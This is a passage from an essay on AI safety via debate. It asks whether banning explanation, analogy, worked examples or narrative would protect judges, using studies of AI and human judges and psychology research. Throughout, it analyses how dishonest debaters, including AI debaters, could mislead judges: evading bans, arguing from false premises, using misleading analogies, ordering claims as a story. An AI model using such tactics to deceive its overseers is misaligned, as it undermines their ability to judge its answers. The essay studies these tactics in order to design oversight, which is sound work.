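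AI judges seem to be less easily swayed by empty reasons than people asked to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models that can interpret images. Each model saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers varied only the explanation attached to the answer. Vague text that could have accompanied any answer made the judges slightly less willing to accept it. An explanation written for a different question made them much less willing, even if the answer was right. Only explanations that fitted the question made them more willing.

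Plain explanations misled judges about as much as rhetorical ones. Cai and colleagues generated plain justifications and arguments using 41 persuasion techniques, and three AI models rated how rhetorical each was. Across the techniques, these ratings had no correlation with how many additional wrong answers the judges accepted. The most rhetorical technique, threats, lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points. The least rhetorical, packing in information, lowered it by 14.4 points, and a plain justification lowered it by 12.7. If debate judges behave the same way, a rule about tone, such as Irving and Askell's suggestion of calm, factual statements, would do little to protect them. Banning explanations altogether would affect how they judge both right and wrong answers.

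A visual marker, which is much closer to evidence than an explanation is, can mislead judges in the same way. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named. The box accurately showed where the object was, even when that object was the wrong answer to the question. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with the explanation and the box.

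Human readers also notice whether an explanation supports its conclusion. Danry and colleagues compared logically valid explanations, which guarantee that the label is correct if they are true, with invalid ones, which do not. On false headlines, deceptive explanations were less effective when they were invalid (a difference of 0.35 points, *p* = 0.02). On true headlines, the difference was not statistically clear. Unlike a bare label, an explanation lets the reader inspect the reasoning and sometimes find a gap in it.

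A liar can avoid gaps in an argument by starting from a false premise. Carro and colleagues quote part of a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, as it did, or only paid for exploratory research into them. The dishonest debater claims that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and adds that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The logic is fine, so someone who checks only the logic will be satisfied. Here an opponent can defeat the argument by stating, without explaining further, that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976.

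Asking people questions may help them find a flaw better than explaining it does. Danry and colleagues mention their own earlier experiment, in which people recognized logically flawed statements better when an AI system turned its information into questions than when an always-correct AI gave them the explanation. A debater limited to claims and evidence could perhaps do something similar by asking a pointed question, if the rule allowed questions.

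### Accepting an answer and choosing between two

In Cai and colleagues' results, the 14 judges rejected fewer answers, both wrong and right, when given plain justifications than when given no explanation. Their average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The acceptance criterion *c* dropped by 0.39, while *d′*, which measures how well judges tell right from wrong, showed no clear change.

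Persuasive explanations can apparently lead judges to accept more wrong answers, even on questions they could answer themselves. On a set of easy questions, the judge models answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations.

Put into the previous section's model of a debate, where an equal boost to both sides cancels out, these averages give the following rough predictions:

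| Who explains | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 65% |
| Both sides | 67% |
| Only the dishonest side | 54% |
| Only the honest side | 74% |

The difference between the top two rows is too small to mean anything. The third row matters more to someone designing debate rules, because it describes a ban that honest debaters obey and dishonest ones evade. A liar who disguises an explanation as a list of facts would gain more from this ban than from no ban. So if judges respond to explanations as these models did, enforcing a ban evenly matters more than whether there is one.

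These figures are predictions, and Cai and colleagues did not test debates. Their judges saw one answer at a time, and nobody pointed out its mistakes. The calculation assumes that explanations for rival answers would each add the same amount, and that the judge's errors about them would be independent. Both assumptions could fail. A good explanation may make the flaw in a rival explanation obvious, which would raise *d′*. Two incompatible but equally fluent explanations may instead confuse the judge. The judges in the study could also see the image, whereas a debate judge often depends on the debaters for the evidence.

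The average also hides large differences between judges. With plain explanations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%), so its *d′* rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The *d′* of InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller open model, fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. The figures for single models are uncertain because there were only 180 questions, but they are a reason not to assume that explanations leave every judge's discriminability unchanged.

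Instructions to the judge can achieve some of what a ban is meant to achieve. Cai and colleagues told ten of the models to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves before judging. Compared with persuasive explanations alone, the first instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and the second by 13%. The models still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations. But the benefit depended heavily on the model. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

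For human judges, Carro and colleagues' experiment offers a direct comparison between one voice and two. Besides debates, they ran what researchers call consultancy, in which a single AI expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. The published percentages show how many people changed their minds:

| Format | Started wrong and switched | Started right and switched |
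|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

With one expert, people gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. They also became more confident but no more accurate, with average confidence rising from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. With two debaters, they gave up wrong answers about three times as readily as right ones. So having an opponent seems to make explanation change minds mostly in the right direction, although both groups were small.

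These rates are better evidence for debate than the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, because random switching would not make people three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. Random switching could explain some of the rise in accuracy, since the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The final score is also compatible with guessing, since with 92 people its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%.

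The gain was largest among people who started with a misconception about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who had the general topic right. The debates corrected many of the mistaken judges but left more than half of them with the wrong answer.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from explanation. Carro and colleagues told every debater to "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", and no group of judges saw debates that left these out. The honest debaters may have won by explaining, or by mentioning facts such as Concorde's first commercial flight.

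Results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop was not statistically significant, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew many of the facts already. If so, they had little to learn from the honest side and could still be misled by the dishonest one. Gemma may also have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

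### Whether a judge can use what the debate taught

A judge can pick the right answer without understanding it, as the photographs of the ice cube show. To test whether judges had learned something more general, Carro and colleagues gave another 89 people a different but related question after the debate. For example, someone might answer a question about the American ban on supersonic flights, read a debate about it, and then say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the related question correctly.

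Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The two scores come from different questions, so the difference may partly reflect how hard each question was. The researchers therefore tested the final score against guessing and got *p* = 1.0 after correcting for the many other tests in the study. Some benefit may still have carried over. The uncorrected value would be about 0.14, and the team's own uncertainty range for the final score is 49% to 67%. Reliably detecting a true accuracy of 58% would take about 275 people, three times as many as took part.

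Their argument for a carry-over rests mainly on a comparison with people who answered the same question before and after. Those judges finished at 57.6%, almost the same as the other group. But the margin of error on the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the two groups could easily differ by more than the entire benefit of debate.

The highest score people could have reached is also unclear. Before any debate, people's beliefs about a general topic matched their answers to the specific question only 67% of the time. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed might therefore still get a related question wrong fairly often. If so, a score of 58% might reflect about half of the possible improvement, but with so few people it might also be luck.

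Even a clear success would have tested knowledge more than understanding. The question about the crash is much easier for anyone who knows that airlines once flew supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues required the honest debaters to argue consistently from general truths like this one, so a judge could pick up the fact without following any explanation, just as they could from a list of bare claims.

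A harder test would have people judge a debate about the air bubble and then ask them what happens to the water when the ice contains a pebble. They couldn't find the answer in any sentence about the bubble, and they would be wrong if they repeated their earlier verdict. If people who had read a free debate did better on the pebble question than people who had read only claims and evidence, the difference would measure what the first group had learned from explanation.

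## Analogies, intuition pumps, worked examples and simplification

In a similar test, *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel had people read about scientific concepts either in literal prose or through a comparison with something familiar, then answer multiple-choice questions. Those who read the literal prose did better on basic details, while those who read the analogies did better on questions about what followed from those details, which are closer to the pebble question. A ban on analogies might therefore do little harm when the judge only needs a fact, but more when the judge has to work out what the fact implies.

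### How an analogy conveys a concept

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping describes how listeners interpret an analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) illustrates it by comparing an atom to the solar system. A listener pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. They then apply the relations between the sun and the planets to the atom, and infer that the electrons revolve around the nucleus. They don't transfer properties of a single object, such as the sun's yellow color.

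Some relations don't transfer either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but listeners transfer only the difference in mass. Gentner attributes this to systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. The difference in mass, together with attraction and distance, determines which body circles which, whereas the difference in temperature doesn't affect the orbits.

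Suppose a comparison pairs the familiar objects *b*₁ and *b*₂ with the unfamiliar objects *t*₁ and *t*₂. The listener drops an attribute A(*b*₁) but carries a relation R(*b*₁, *b*₂) over as R(*t*₁, *t*₂). The listener is more likely to keep two relations if a third, such as "causes", links them.

These rules depend only on how the listener's knowledge fits together, not on truth, so a false conclusion that belongs to a tidy causal story should transfer more easily than an isolated true one. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, add that listeners must check each transferred conclusion against what they already know about the unfamiliar case. A debate judge usually knows too little to do this, so the opponent has to do most of the checking.

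A dishonest opponent can also attack a good analogy on irrelevant grounds. Gentner's comparison of a battery to a reservoir works because both store energy and release it to power something else. The two differ in size, shape and color, but none of this weakens the comparison. A long list of such differences may still impress a judge who doesn't realize that only the relations matter.

### The tumor and the fortress

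Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, measured how much one analogy helps with a problem that most people fail to solve. In the problem, a doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumor. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in front of it, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

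Some of the students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general sends a small group down each road and they all reach the fortress together. Of the 47 students who read this story and were free to use it as a hint, 76% thought of the converging rays, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. Another 45 students read about a general who used the same maneuver to hold a parade, which made the general's problem less like the doctor's, and 49% of them found the solution.

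The hint mattered a great deal. In a later experiment, people memorized the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the problem (92%), compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint (20%). Probably only one of those 3 used the story. A debater who says "this is like the general and the fortress" supplies the hint. A ban that let debaters describe a similar case as evidence, but not say how it resembles the question, could leave judges without that hint.

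A ban would hurt the honest side less than the gap between 8% and 76% suggests, because Gick and Holyoak's students had to invent the solution, whereas a debate judge would read it. A debater could still make the bare claim "Aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions", and many judges would see immediately why it would work.

Another of their experiments offers a rough comparison of good and bad analogies. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves before they tried the doctor's. Many wrote down several ideas, which the researchers then traced from one problem to the other:

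| Idea for the general | Matching idea for the doctor | Had the first idea, then the second | Did not have the first idea, but had the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups down different roads | Weak rays from different directions (works) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Small groups one after another | Radiation spread out over time (fails) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |

Spreading the radiation out fails because the rays still affect the tumor and the healthy tissue equally. Students who had the first idea were about 28 percentage points more likely to have the second, whether or not the second was any good. That would be a tie between *h* and *d*. But the students chose their own ideas, some may have had both, and they were told to write down even proposals they later rejected.

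The fortress story also narrowed the solutions people considered. Without a story, 28% of students suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% with the fortress story. A judge absorbed in a dishonest debater's comparison may likewise stop looking for what it leaves out.

### Two ways to picture an electric current

Even a sound analogy can mislead people about part of its subject. Gentner and Gentner studied two common ways of picturing electricity. In one, current is water, a battery is a tank or pump, and a resistor (a component that hinders the current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the other, current is a crowd pushing along a corridor, and a resistor is a gate. Both pictures explain why a stronger push produces more current and a greater obstacle less. They should differ in how easily people see what happens when someone adds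 a second battery or resistor to a simple circuit:

| Addition to the circuit | Effect on the current | Picture that should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Second battery, in line with the first | Rises | Either |
| Second battery, side by side with the first | Stays the same | Water: two tanks at the same height give no more pressure than one |
| Second resistor, in line with the first | Falls | Either |
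| Second resistor, side by side with the first | Rises | Crowd: two gates let more people through than one |

In the first experiment, 36 students with little knowledge of physics predicted these effects and said how they had pictured the current. Seven consistently pictured a fluid and eight consistently pictured moving objects. Those who pictured a fluid did better on batteries than on resistors, and those who pictured moving objects did the reverse. This fits the theory, but with only 15 people the result is borderline. The published test statistic, F(1, 13) = 4.53, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.053, although Gentner and Gentner report it as below 0.05.

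In their second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught 18 people to think of electric current as either flowing water or a moving crowd of mice. When asked about two resistors side by side, people who had learned the crowd analogy said 93% of the time that the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63% for those who had learned the water analogy. The water analogy was expected to help more with batteries, which it compares to water tanks, but it did not, apparently because people did not understand water tanks either. When they were asked how the flow of water or mice would change, no group got more than 42% right. A judge who misunderstands the familiar half of an analogy will carry the misunderstanding over to the subject it is meant to explain.

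Suppose two debaters argue about whether adding a second resistor in parallel with the first raises or lowers the current. The dishonest debater can borrow the textbook comparison of electricity to water and say that "two narrow pipes obstruct the flow more than one", which sounds like common sense. One person whom Gentner and Gentner interviewed reasoned this way and got the wrong answer, then got the right one when the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead.

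An honest debater could respond with the crowd analogy, but then the judge would have two credible analogies with opposite conclusions. It may be better to correct the water analogy by pointing out that a second pipe beside the first gives the water another way through. The judge can follow that without learning anything new about electricity, and the dishonest debater cannot easily reject an analogy they introduced. The honest debater can make this rebuttal only if the rules allow analogies.

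### Misconceptions that survive a warning

Teachers often use an analogy and then say where it breaks down. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) found that such warnings often fail. Using open-ended interviews with medical students, it identified eight ways in which analogies produce misconceptions. One analogy compares blood vessels to household plumbing. The students knew that blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, unlike the pipes and steady pressure in a house. But when they considered what opposes blood flow, they ignored the effects of stretching and pulsing, or reinterpreted them as the kind of resistance found in a narrow pipe.

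The students also compared a failing heart to a balloon that has gone saggy from overstretching. The comparison describes the heart's enlarged appearance well, but it suggests that the heart fails because it has stretched, when according to Spiro and colleagues it enlarges because it is failing. A dishonest debater could easily exploit this reversal of cause and effect.

The interviews don't show how common these mistakes would be among students who had never heard the analogies. Spiro and colleagues took their examples from research with other aims, and inferred each analogy's influence from its resemblance to the mistake. The inference is still plausible. They recommend correcting a powerful analogy with another that supplies what the first leaves out or gets wrong, which an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to do.

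A ban would block both the original analogy and its correction, but it could not remove the comparisons built into ordinary words. Spiro and colleagues found that students took the "compliance" of a blood vessel, a technical term for its stretchiness, to mean that the vessel gives way or obeys orders. They also note that teachers call the period between heartbeats "drainage" or "run-off", which leads students to picture blood seeping away passively, when in fact the stretched arteries are actively squeezing it onwards. The ban would allow a debater to say "Blood drains from the arteries between beats", because that is a bare claim. An honest debater could answer that the artery walls push the blood, but could not compare them to a stretched balloon letting out its air.

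People also differ in how much they gain from an analogy. Gray and Holyoak's *Teaching by Analogy* (2021) reviews evidence that analogies usually help students learn science and mathematics. But comparing two situations takes up working memory, which can hold only a little information at once. Students who know more tend to benefit more, and some research suggests that analogies can even harm weaker students. In 2025, Zekai Shao, Siyu Yuan and colleagues gave high-school students biology and physics analogies written by language models. The analogies improved understanding, particularly in biology, but the researchers concluded that students needed a teacher's guidance to avoid becoming overconfident and relying too much on the analogies.

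### Intuition pumps

Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticize a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following written rules for replying to Chinese messages. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program.

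Dennett came to use the term "intuition pump" more favorably. In *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (Brockman, 1996), he describes Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon as intuition pumps that are full of holes as arguments but have shaped how people think for centuries. "They're not arguments, they're stories", he says, and he considers them useful when used correctly. A debater could use one to change how a judge sees a problem, but it would not prove that the new view is correct.

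*The Mind's I*, which Dennett wrote with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, offers a way to find misleading intuition pumps. You change the details of the story one at a time and see whether the intuition survives. Dennett calls this turning the knobs, and *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects his explanations of it. Hofstadter objected that the phrase "bits of paper" in Searle's Chinese room story made readers imagine a far smaller program than any that could hold a conversation in Chinese. Dennett argues that once people think about the whole system and everything the program would have to do, it no longer seems obvious that nothing in the room understands. Searle was unconvinced, and complained that Hofstadter had misquoted "bits" as "a few slips".

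The same test works on the huge shell of ice from the bubble puzzle, which floats almost entirely in the air. Whether the bubble is the size of a grape or a football, letting the air out hardly affects the water level. If a pebble replaces the air, the level falls when the ice melts. So the intuition stays the same when the bubble's size changes, which is irrelevant, and changes with the weight of its contents, which is relevant. An intuition pump would be suspect if its result changed with irrelevant details but not with relevant ones.

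In a debate, the opponent has every reason to vary the details of an intuition pump, which Dennett calls turning the knobs. This is an argument for letting both sides use intuition pumps, because each changed version is itself a small thought experiment that a ban would exclude. However, Dennett supports his view with examples, not measurements of how often people reach the right verdict. He considers some intuition pumps excellent, others dubious and only a few downright deceptive. Most of his examples come from philosophers who believed their own conclusions, and an AI trained to win debates might produce the deceptive kind much more often.

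### Worked examples

The educational psychologist John Sweller explains the benefits of worked examples in terms of cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. A beginner solving an equation has to remember the goal, the current line and the possible next moves, which leaves little room for learning the rule. Reading a finished solution removes the need to search for the next move. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who had studied solved algebra problems later worked faster and made fewer errors than students who had practiced solving them, but only on new problems with the same structure as the ones they had studied.

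*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023), by Christina Barbieri and colleagues, combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 68% of the comparison group. Correct examples worked better alone than together with incorrect ones. This suggests that worked examples help people learn a correct method, but such studies don't measure how well a false example persuades, because nobody in them is trying to teach a wrong method.

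The ice cube puzzle gives an idea of both sides' prospects. The honest debater's bare claims left the judge to work out that the meltwater takes up exactly as much room as the water the cube displaced. The example with 100 grams of ice supplies this step, because that much ice displaces 100 cubic centimetres of water while it floats and melts into the same amount. The size of the bubble does not enter the calculation, and a judge who doubts this can repeat it with other bubbles (all volumes are in cubic centimetres):

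| Bubble | Whole cube | Below the surface | Above the surface | Meltwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| 20 | 129 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 200 | 309 | 100 | 209 | 100 |

A dishonest debater can produce a worked example that looks just as careful. The debater says that the ice cube measures 129 cubic centimetres and the meltwater only 100, so 29 cubic centimetres disappear, and the level in a glass with a surface of 50 square centimetres falls by nearly 6 millimetres. The figures for the cube and the meltwater are correct, and so is the arithmetic, but the debater has wrongly assumed, without saying so, that the whole cube was under water.

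An opponent can point out that 29 of the 129 cubic centimetres were above the surface, where they displaced no water. The judge can check this against the picture of a floating ice cube. Worked examples probably favor the honest side more than analogies do, because each step is separate and an opponent can identify the one that is wrong or missing, as in the debates about prime numbers. But if nobody points out the missing assumption, the exact figures may make the false answer more convincing than a vague claim would.

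A liar can also choose an unusual example. Two plus two equals two times two, but it would be wrong to conclude that adding and multiplying always give the same result. The honest debater can answer with a single counterexample, since three plus three is six and three times three is nine. Even a strict rule might allow this reply, because it can be checked.

### Simplifications that are false but useful

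Some explanations work because part of them is untrue. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Her examples include the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the model makes it easier to understand how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another, and its errors are small enough to ignore for many purposes. Elgin argues that these falsehoods are part of scientific understanding, and that scientists do not always intend to replace them with exact truths.

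A rule that admits only literally true claims would exclude simplifications such as "The air in the bubble weighs nothing", because 20 cubic centimetres of air weigh about 0.024 grams. A dishonest opponent could point this out and add that the escaping air therefore takes weight away from the cube, which makes the level fall. The fall would be about five thousandths of a millimetre in the same glass, but the correction is true and sounds more rigorous than the simplification.

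Even so, the opponent's conclusion is wrong. Air supports objects as water does, though only slightly. Because of the bubble, an extra 20 cubic centimetres of the cube sits above the water, so the cube gains support equal to the weight of 20 cubic centimetres of air. If the air inside the bubble is as dense as the air outside, this support cancels the weight of the air in the bubble. The honest debater now has to explain the buoyancy of air as well, to defend a simplification that never affected the answer.

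"The level stays the same" is not exactly true either. Even if the cube had no bubble, the surrounding air would help support the 9 cubic centimetres of ice above the water. The cube therefore displaces slightly less than 100 cubic centimetres of water, and the level rises by about two thousandths of a millimetre when it melts. (This ignores temperature changes, which can have larger effects.) A strict enough rule requiring literal truth would therefore forbid the accepted answer.

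Often a small change in wording solves the problem. "The air weighs almost nothing" and "the air changes the level by less than a hundredth of a millimetre" are both true. From the second, the judge also learns how much the simplification matters, which a dishonest correction leaves out. So a rule of literal truth should put the honest side at little disadvantage where debaters can calculate the size of an error.

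Other simplifications are false even with "almost" added. Electrons don't orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, and physicists gave up that picture in the 1920s. A teacher can still use it to explain that electrical attraction holds an atom together. But if an honest debater uses it, an opponent can correctly object that electrons don't follow such orbits, and the debater must then explain which conclusions still hold. A dishonest debater could use the same picture to argue that atoms should collapse, since an orbiting charge would lose energy and spiral inwards. Banning the picture would help or hurt the honest side depending on which conclusion was in dispute.

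Dennett's rule of thumb is that thought experiments become less useful the further they depart from reality, and the same may be true of simplifications in debate. He accepts Galileo imagining surfaces without friction but dismisses philosophers who imagine a cow giving birth to a shark. Debaters could argue about whether a simplification departs too far, but only if the rules let them introduce it.

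### Analogies with a list of correspondences

A milder rule would allow an analogy only if the debater lists what corresponds to what. Gray and Holyoak similarly advise teachers to explain the correspondences in full and say where the comparison fails, because students who are simply told that a cell is like a restaurant kitchen may not know which features of the kitchen matter.

An experiment published by Bean and colleagues in 1990 used a factory to explain a cell to high-school students. For example, it compared mitochondria to the factory's power plant because both supply energy. Students who received a picture, a guide to the correspondences and direct instruction did better on a later test than students who received only the guide and students who read a textbook chapter. So a list of correspondences alone may not be enough, and a text-only debate couldn't include the picture.

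In a debate, the main advantage of a list is that it turns one vague comparison into several claims that an opponent can challenge separately. Take the dishonest comparison between air leaving the ice and a bather leaving the tub. The debater would have to write something like the first two columns below, and the opponent would supply the third:

| In the tub | In the glass | Opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
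| The bather is in the tub | The air is in the ice | True |
| The bather climbs out | The air escapes | True |
| The bather's weight was displacing water | The air's weight was displacing water | The air weighs 0.024 grams |
| The level falls when that weight leaves | The level falls when that weight leaves | There is almost no weight to leave |

The third row exposes the error, but a debater who had to list only objects could write "the bather is the air, the tub is the glass" and stop before reaching that row. Structure mapping suggests a better rule. Because listeners transfer relations, especially connected ones, the debater should have to list the relations that produce the conclusion.

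If the rule allowed it, the honest side could also answer with a better comparison, such as a beach ball floating in the tub. The ball takes up a lot of room, but lifting it out hardly changes the water level because it weighs so little. The judge may remember this longer than a figure in grams, and the comparison fits the case accurately where the one with the bather does not.

The rule makes debate harder for honest debaters too, because good analogies rarely match perfectly. In the fortress story, mines endanger the army, which corresponds to the rays, whereas in the hospital the rays themselves endanger healthy tissue. Gick and Holyoak point out this mismatch, yet the story helped most people solve the problem. A dishonest opponent could present the mismatch as a fatal flaw, and the honest debater would have to explain that the solution depends only on weak forces meeting at one point.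 Listing four correspondences and defending one could use up most of a 100-word turn.

A list of correspondences can also be accurate and still leave the judge with the wrong answer. In the dispute about two resistors side by side, the dishonest debater could truthfully write that the water corresponds to the current, the pressure to the voltage, and a narrow pipe to a resistor. Gentner and Gentner use almost the same list to explain why the analogy is a good one. The mistake comes from imagining the second narrow pipe after the first instead of beside it, and nothing in the list rules this out. The rule would have to require debaters to include the disputed arrangement, by writing that resistors side by side correspond to narrow pipes side by side. A debater who had to write that would find it much harder to claim that the second pipe reduces the flow.

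## Narrative: arranging the evidence as a connected account

Analogies and worked examples help a judge grasp a general relationship, such as the one between a floating object and the water it displaces. But many disputes are about what happened in a particular case, such as who took a necklace, why a company's computers failed, or how two men outside a bar came to fight. In these disputes, debaters would probably miss narrative most.

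### A story, an explanation and an order of telling

A debater can explain without telling a story. "A floating object displaces its own weight of water" helps explain why the level in the glass stays the same, but it doesn't describe an event. A narrative describes particular events over time and, if people are involved, includes what they wanted.

Narrative also differs from the order in which a debater presents claims. OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011), a blog post about the psychology of legal verdicts, lists some opening statements from the materials of a well-known experiment. A police officer on foot patrol at nine in the evening hears loud voices from the direction of a bar. Outside the bar, a man named Johnson laughs at another named Caldwell. Johnson later kills Caldwell, and the court has to decide whether this was murder or self-defense.

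Those statements are in chronological order, but they are still bare claims. They become a narrative when someone adds that Johnson laughed because he had come looking for a fight, or because he didn't take Caldwell's anger seriously. A prosecutor could use the first version and a defense lawyer the second, both with the same evidence about the laugh.

### How jurors turn evidence into a verdict

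The psychologists Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors deal with such evidence by turning it into a story. According to their story model, a juror combines the testimony with knowledge of similar events and an expectation that a complete story includes a triggering event, a goal, an action and its consequences. The juror also learns from the court's instructions what each verdict requires, and then picks the verdict that best fits the story. For example, if Johnson is pinned against a wall in the story, the juror must decide whether that counts as being unable to escape.

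*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) describes what makes jurors accept a story and feel sure of it. Two considerations are coverage, which is how much of the evidence the story accounts for, and coherence, which combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. Jurors should also be more confident when the story is unique, meaning that no other coherent story fits the evidence.

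Several studies support the model. In Pennington and Hastie's interviews, people who had chosen different verdicts in the same case had constructed different stories but understood the legal categories in much the same way. In a memory test, people recognized more of the statements that belonged to the story matching their verdict. They also "recognized" more statements that fitted that story but had never been in evidence. A debate judge might likewise credit a debater with a claim that nobody made.

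In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), twenty students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three relied mainly on the legal requirements, and two fitted no category. None relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against, which is roughly what a debate limited to bare claims would provide.

So judges would probably still think in stories if narrative were banned, but they would have to make their own from the claims. The interviews and memory tests do not prove that stories determine verdicts, though, because a juror could choose a verdict first and then invent a story to justify it.

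### The same hundred sentences in two orders

Pennington and Hastie tested this by changing how easily jurors could build each side's story. They played 130 students a recorded summary of the Johnson trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defense evidence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The students then chose a verdict of guilty of murder or not guilty.

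| Prosecution evidence | Defense evidence | Chose "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution had story order than when only the defense did. When both sides had the same order, the rate hardly depended on which order it was, because story order helped the two sides about equally and the effects nearly cancelled out.

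If the four groups were of similar size, each had about 32 people. The 47-point difference then has a margin of error of about 21 points, so there is little doubt that being the only side with a story is a large advantage. The 4-point difference between the two even-handed conditions has a margin of about 24 points, so the true effect could be sizeable in either direction. Still, an even-handed ban would probably change verdicts by much less than 47 points.

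As with explanation, a ban that only honest debaters obey could make the judge much less accurate. In the debate model used earlier, the judge is right 76% of the time when neither side has a story. If only the dishonest debater had one, and it gave an advantage as large as the one Pennington and Hastie measured, the judge would be right only about 53% of the time. If only the honest debater gained that advantage, the judge would be right about 91% of the time. Both figures are projections from a single murder case.

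A ban on narrative would be easy to evade, because story order added no words to the evidence. A debater could comply by listing bare claims from the earliest event to the latest, and still gain the full advantage of story order. An honest debater who put the strongest evidence first would lose that advantage. To enforce the ban evenly, a designer would have to control the order of the claims as well as their content.

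The experiment could not show whether *h* is larger than *d*, because neither verdict counted as correct. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. Two good stories should have made each seem less unique. A judge who reads two well-told accounts may therefore feel surer without being more accurate.

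Changing how the judge decides may be a better remedy than a ban. The two psychologists later found that people who gave one verdict at the end of a case reasoned as the story model predicts, while people who gave a rating after each block of evidence adjusted a running estimate. A debate judge could likewise state a probability after every turn. However, most experiments on the order of legal evidence have found that later items carry more weight, so this judge might favor whoever speaks last.

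Instructions about sources might also help. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, warn that a consistent, plausible story can lead jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of the witnesses behind it. They advise courts to give jurors more guidance on credibility and on how strongly each piece of evidence supports the conclusion. In a small pilot study, four professional judges also built stories but spent much more time than jurors on both issues.

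### When only one account holds together

In the Johnson case, both the prosecution and the defense had a workable story. In many debates only one side will, and the story model predicts that judges accept a coherent account when it has no coherent rival. If only the true account is coherent, allowing narrative is more like giving story order to the honest side alone than like the experiment's even-handed conditions. Going by the table, that would raise correct verdicts from 63% to 78% if the prosecution were right, and from 37% to 69% if the defense were. A ban would remove this gain. The comparison is rough, because a good story told out of order is still better than no good story.

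True accounts may be more coherent than false ones, because everything that the evidence correctly records really happened, so a true story can in principle account for all of it. A false story has to leave some of the evidence out or treat it as a coincidence, and an opponent can point this out.

A detailed story also gives the opponent more to check. At the 1995 murder trial of the former football star O.J. Simpson, the prosecution committed early to a detailed account of the police investigation. Hastie and Pennington note that the defense benefited from exposing many small inconsistencies between the investigators' descriptions of their work. An honest debater could use the same tactic against an invented story, but a dishonest one could use it against a true story whose witnesses remember trivial details differently.

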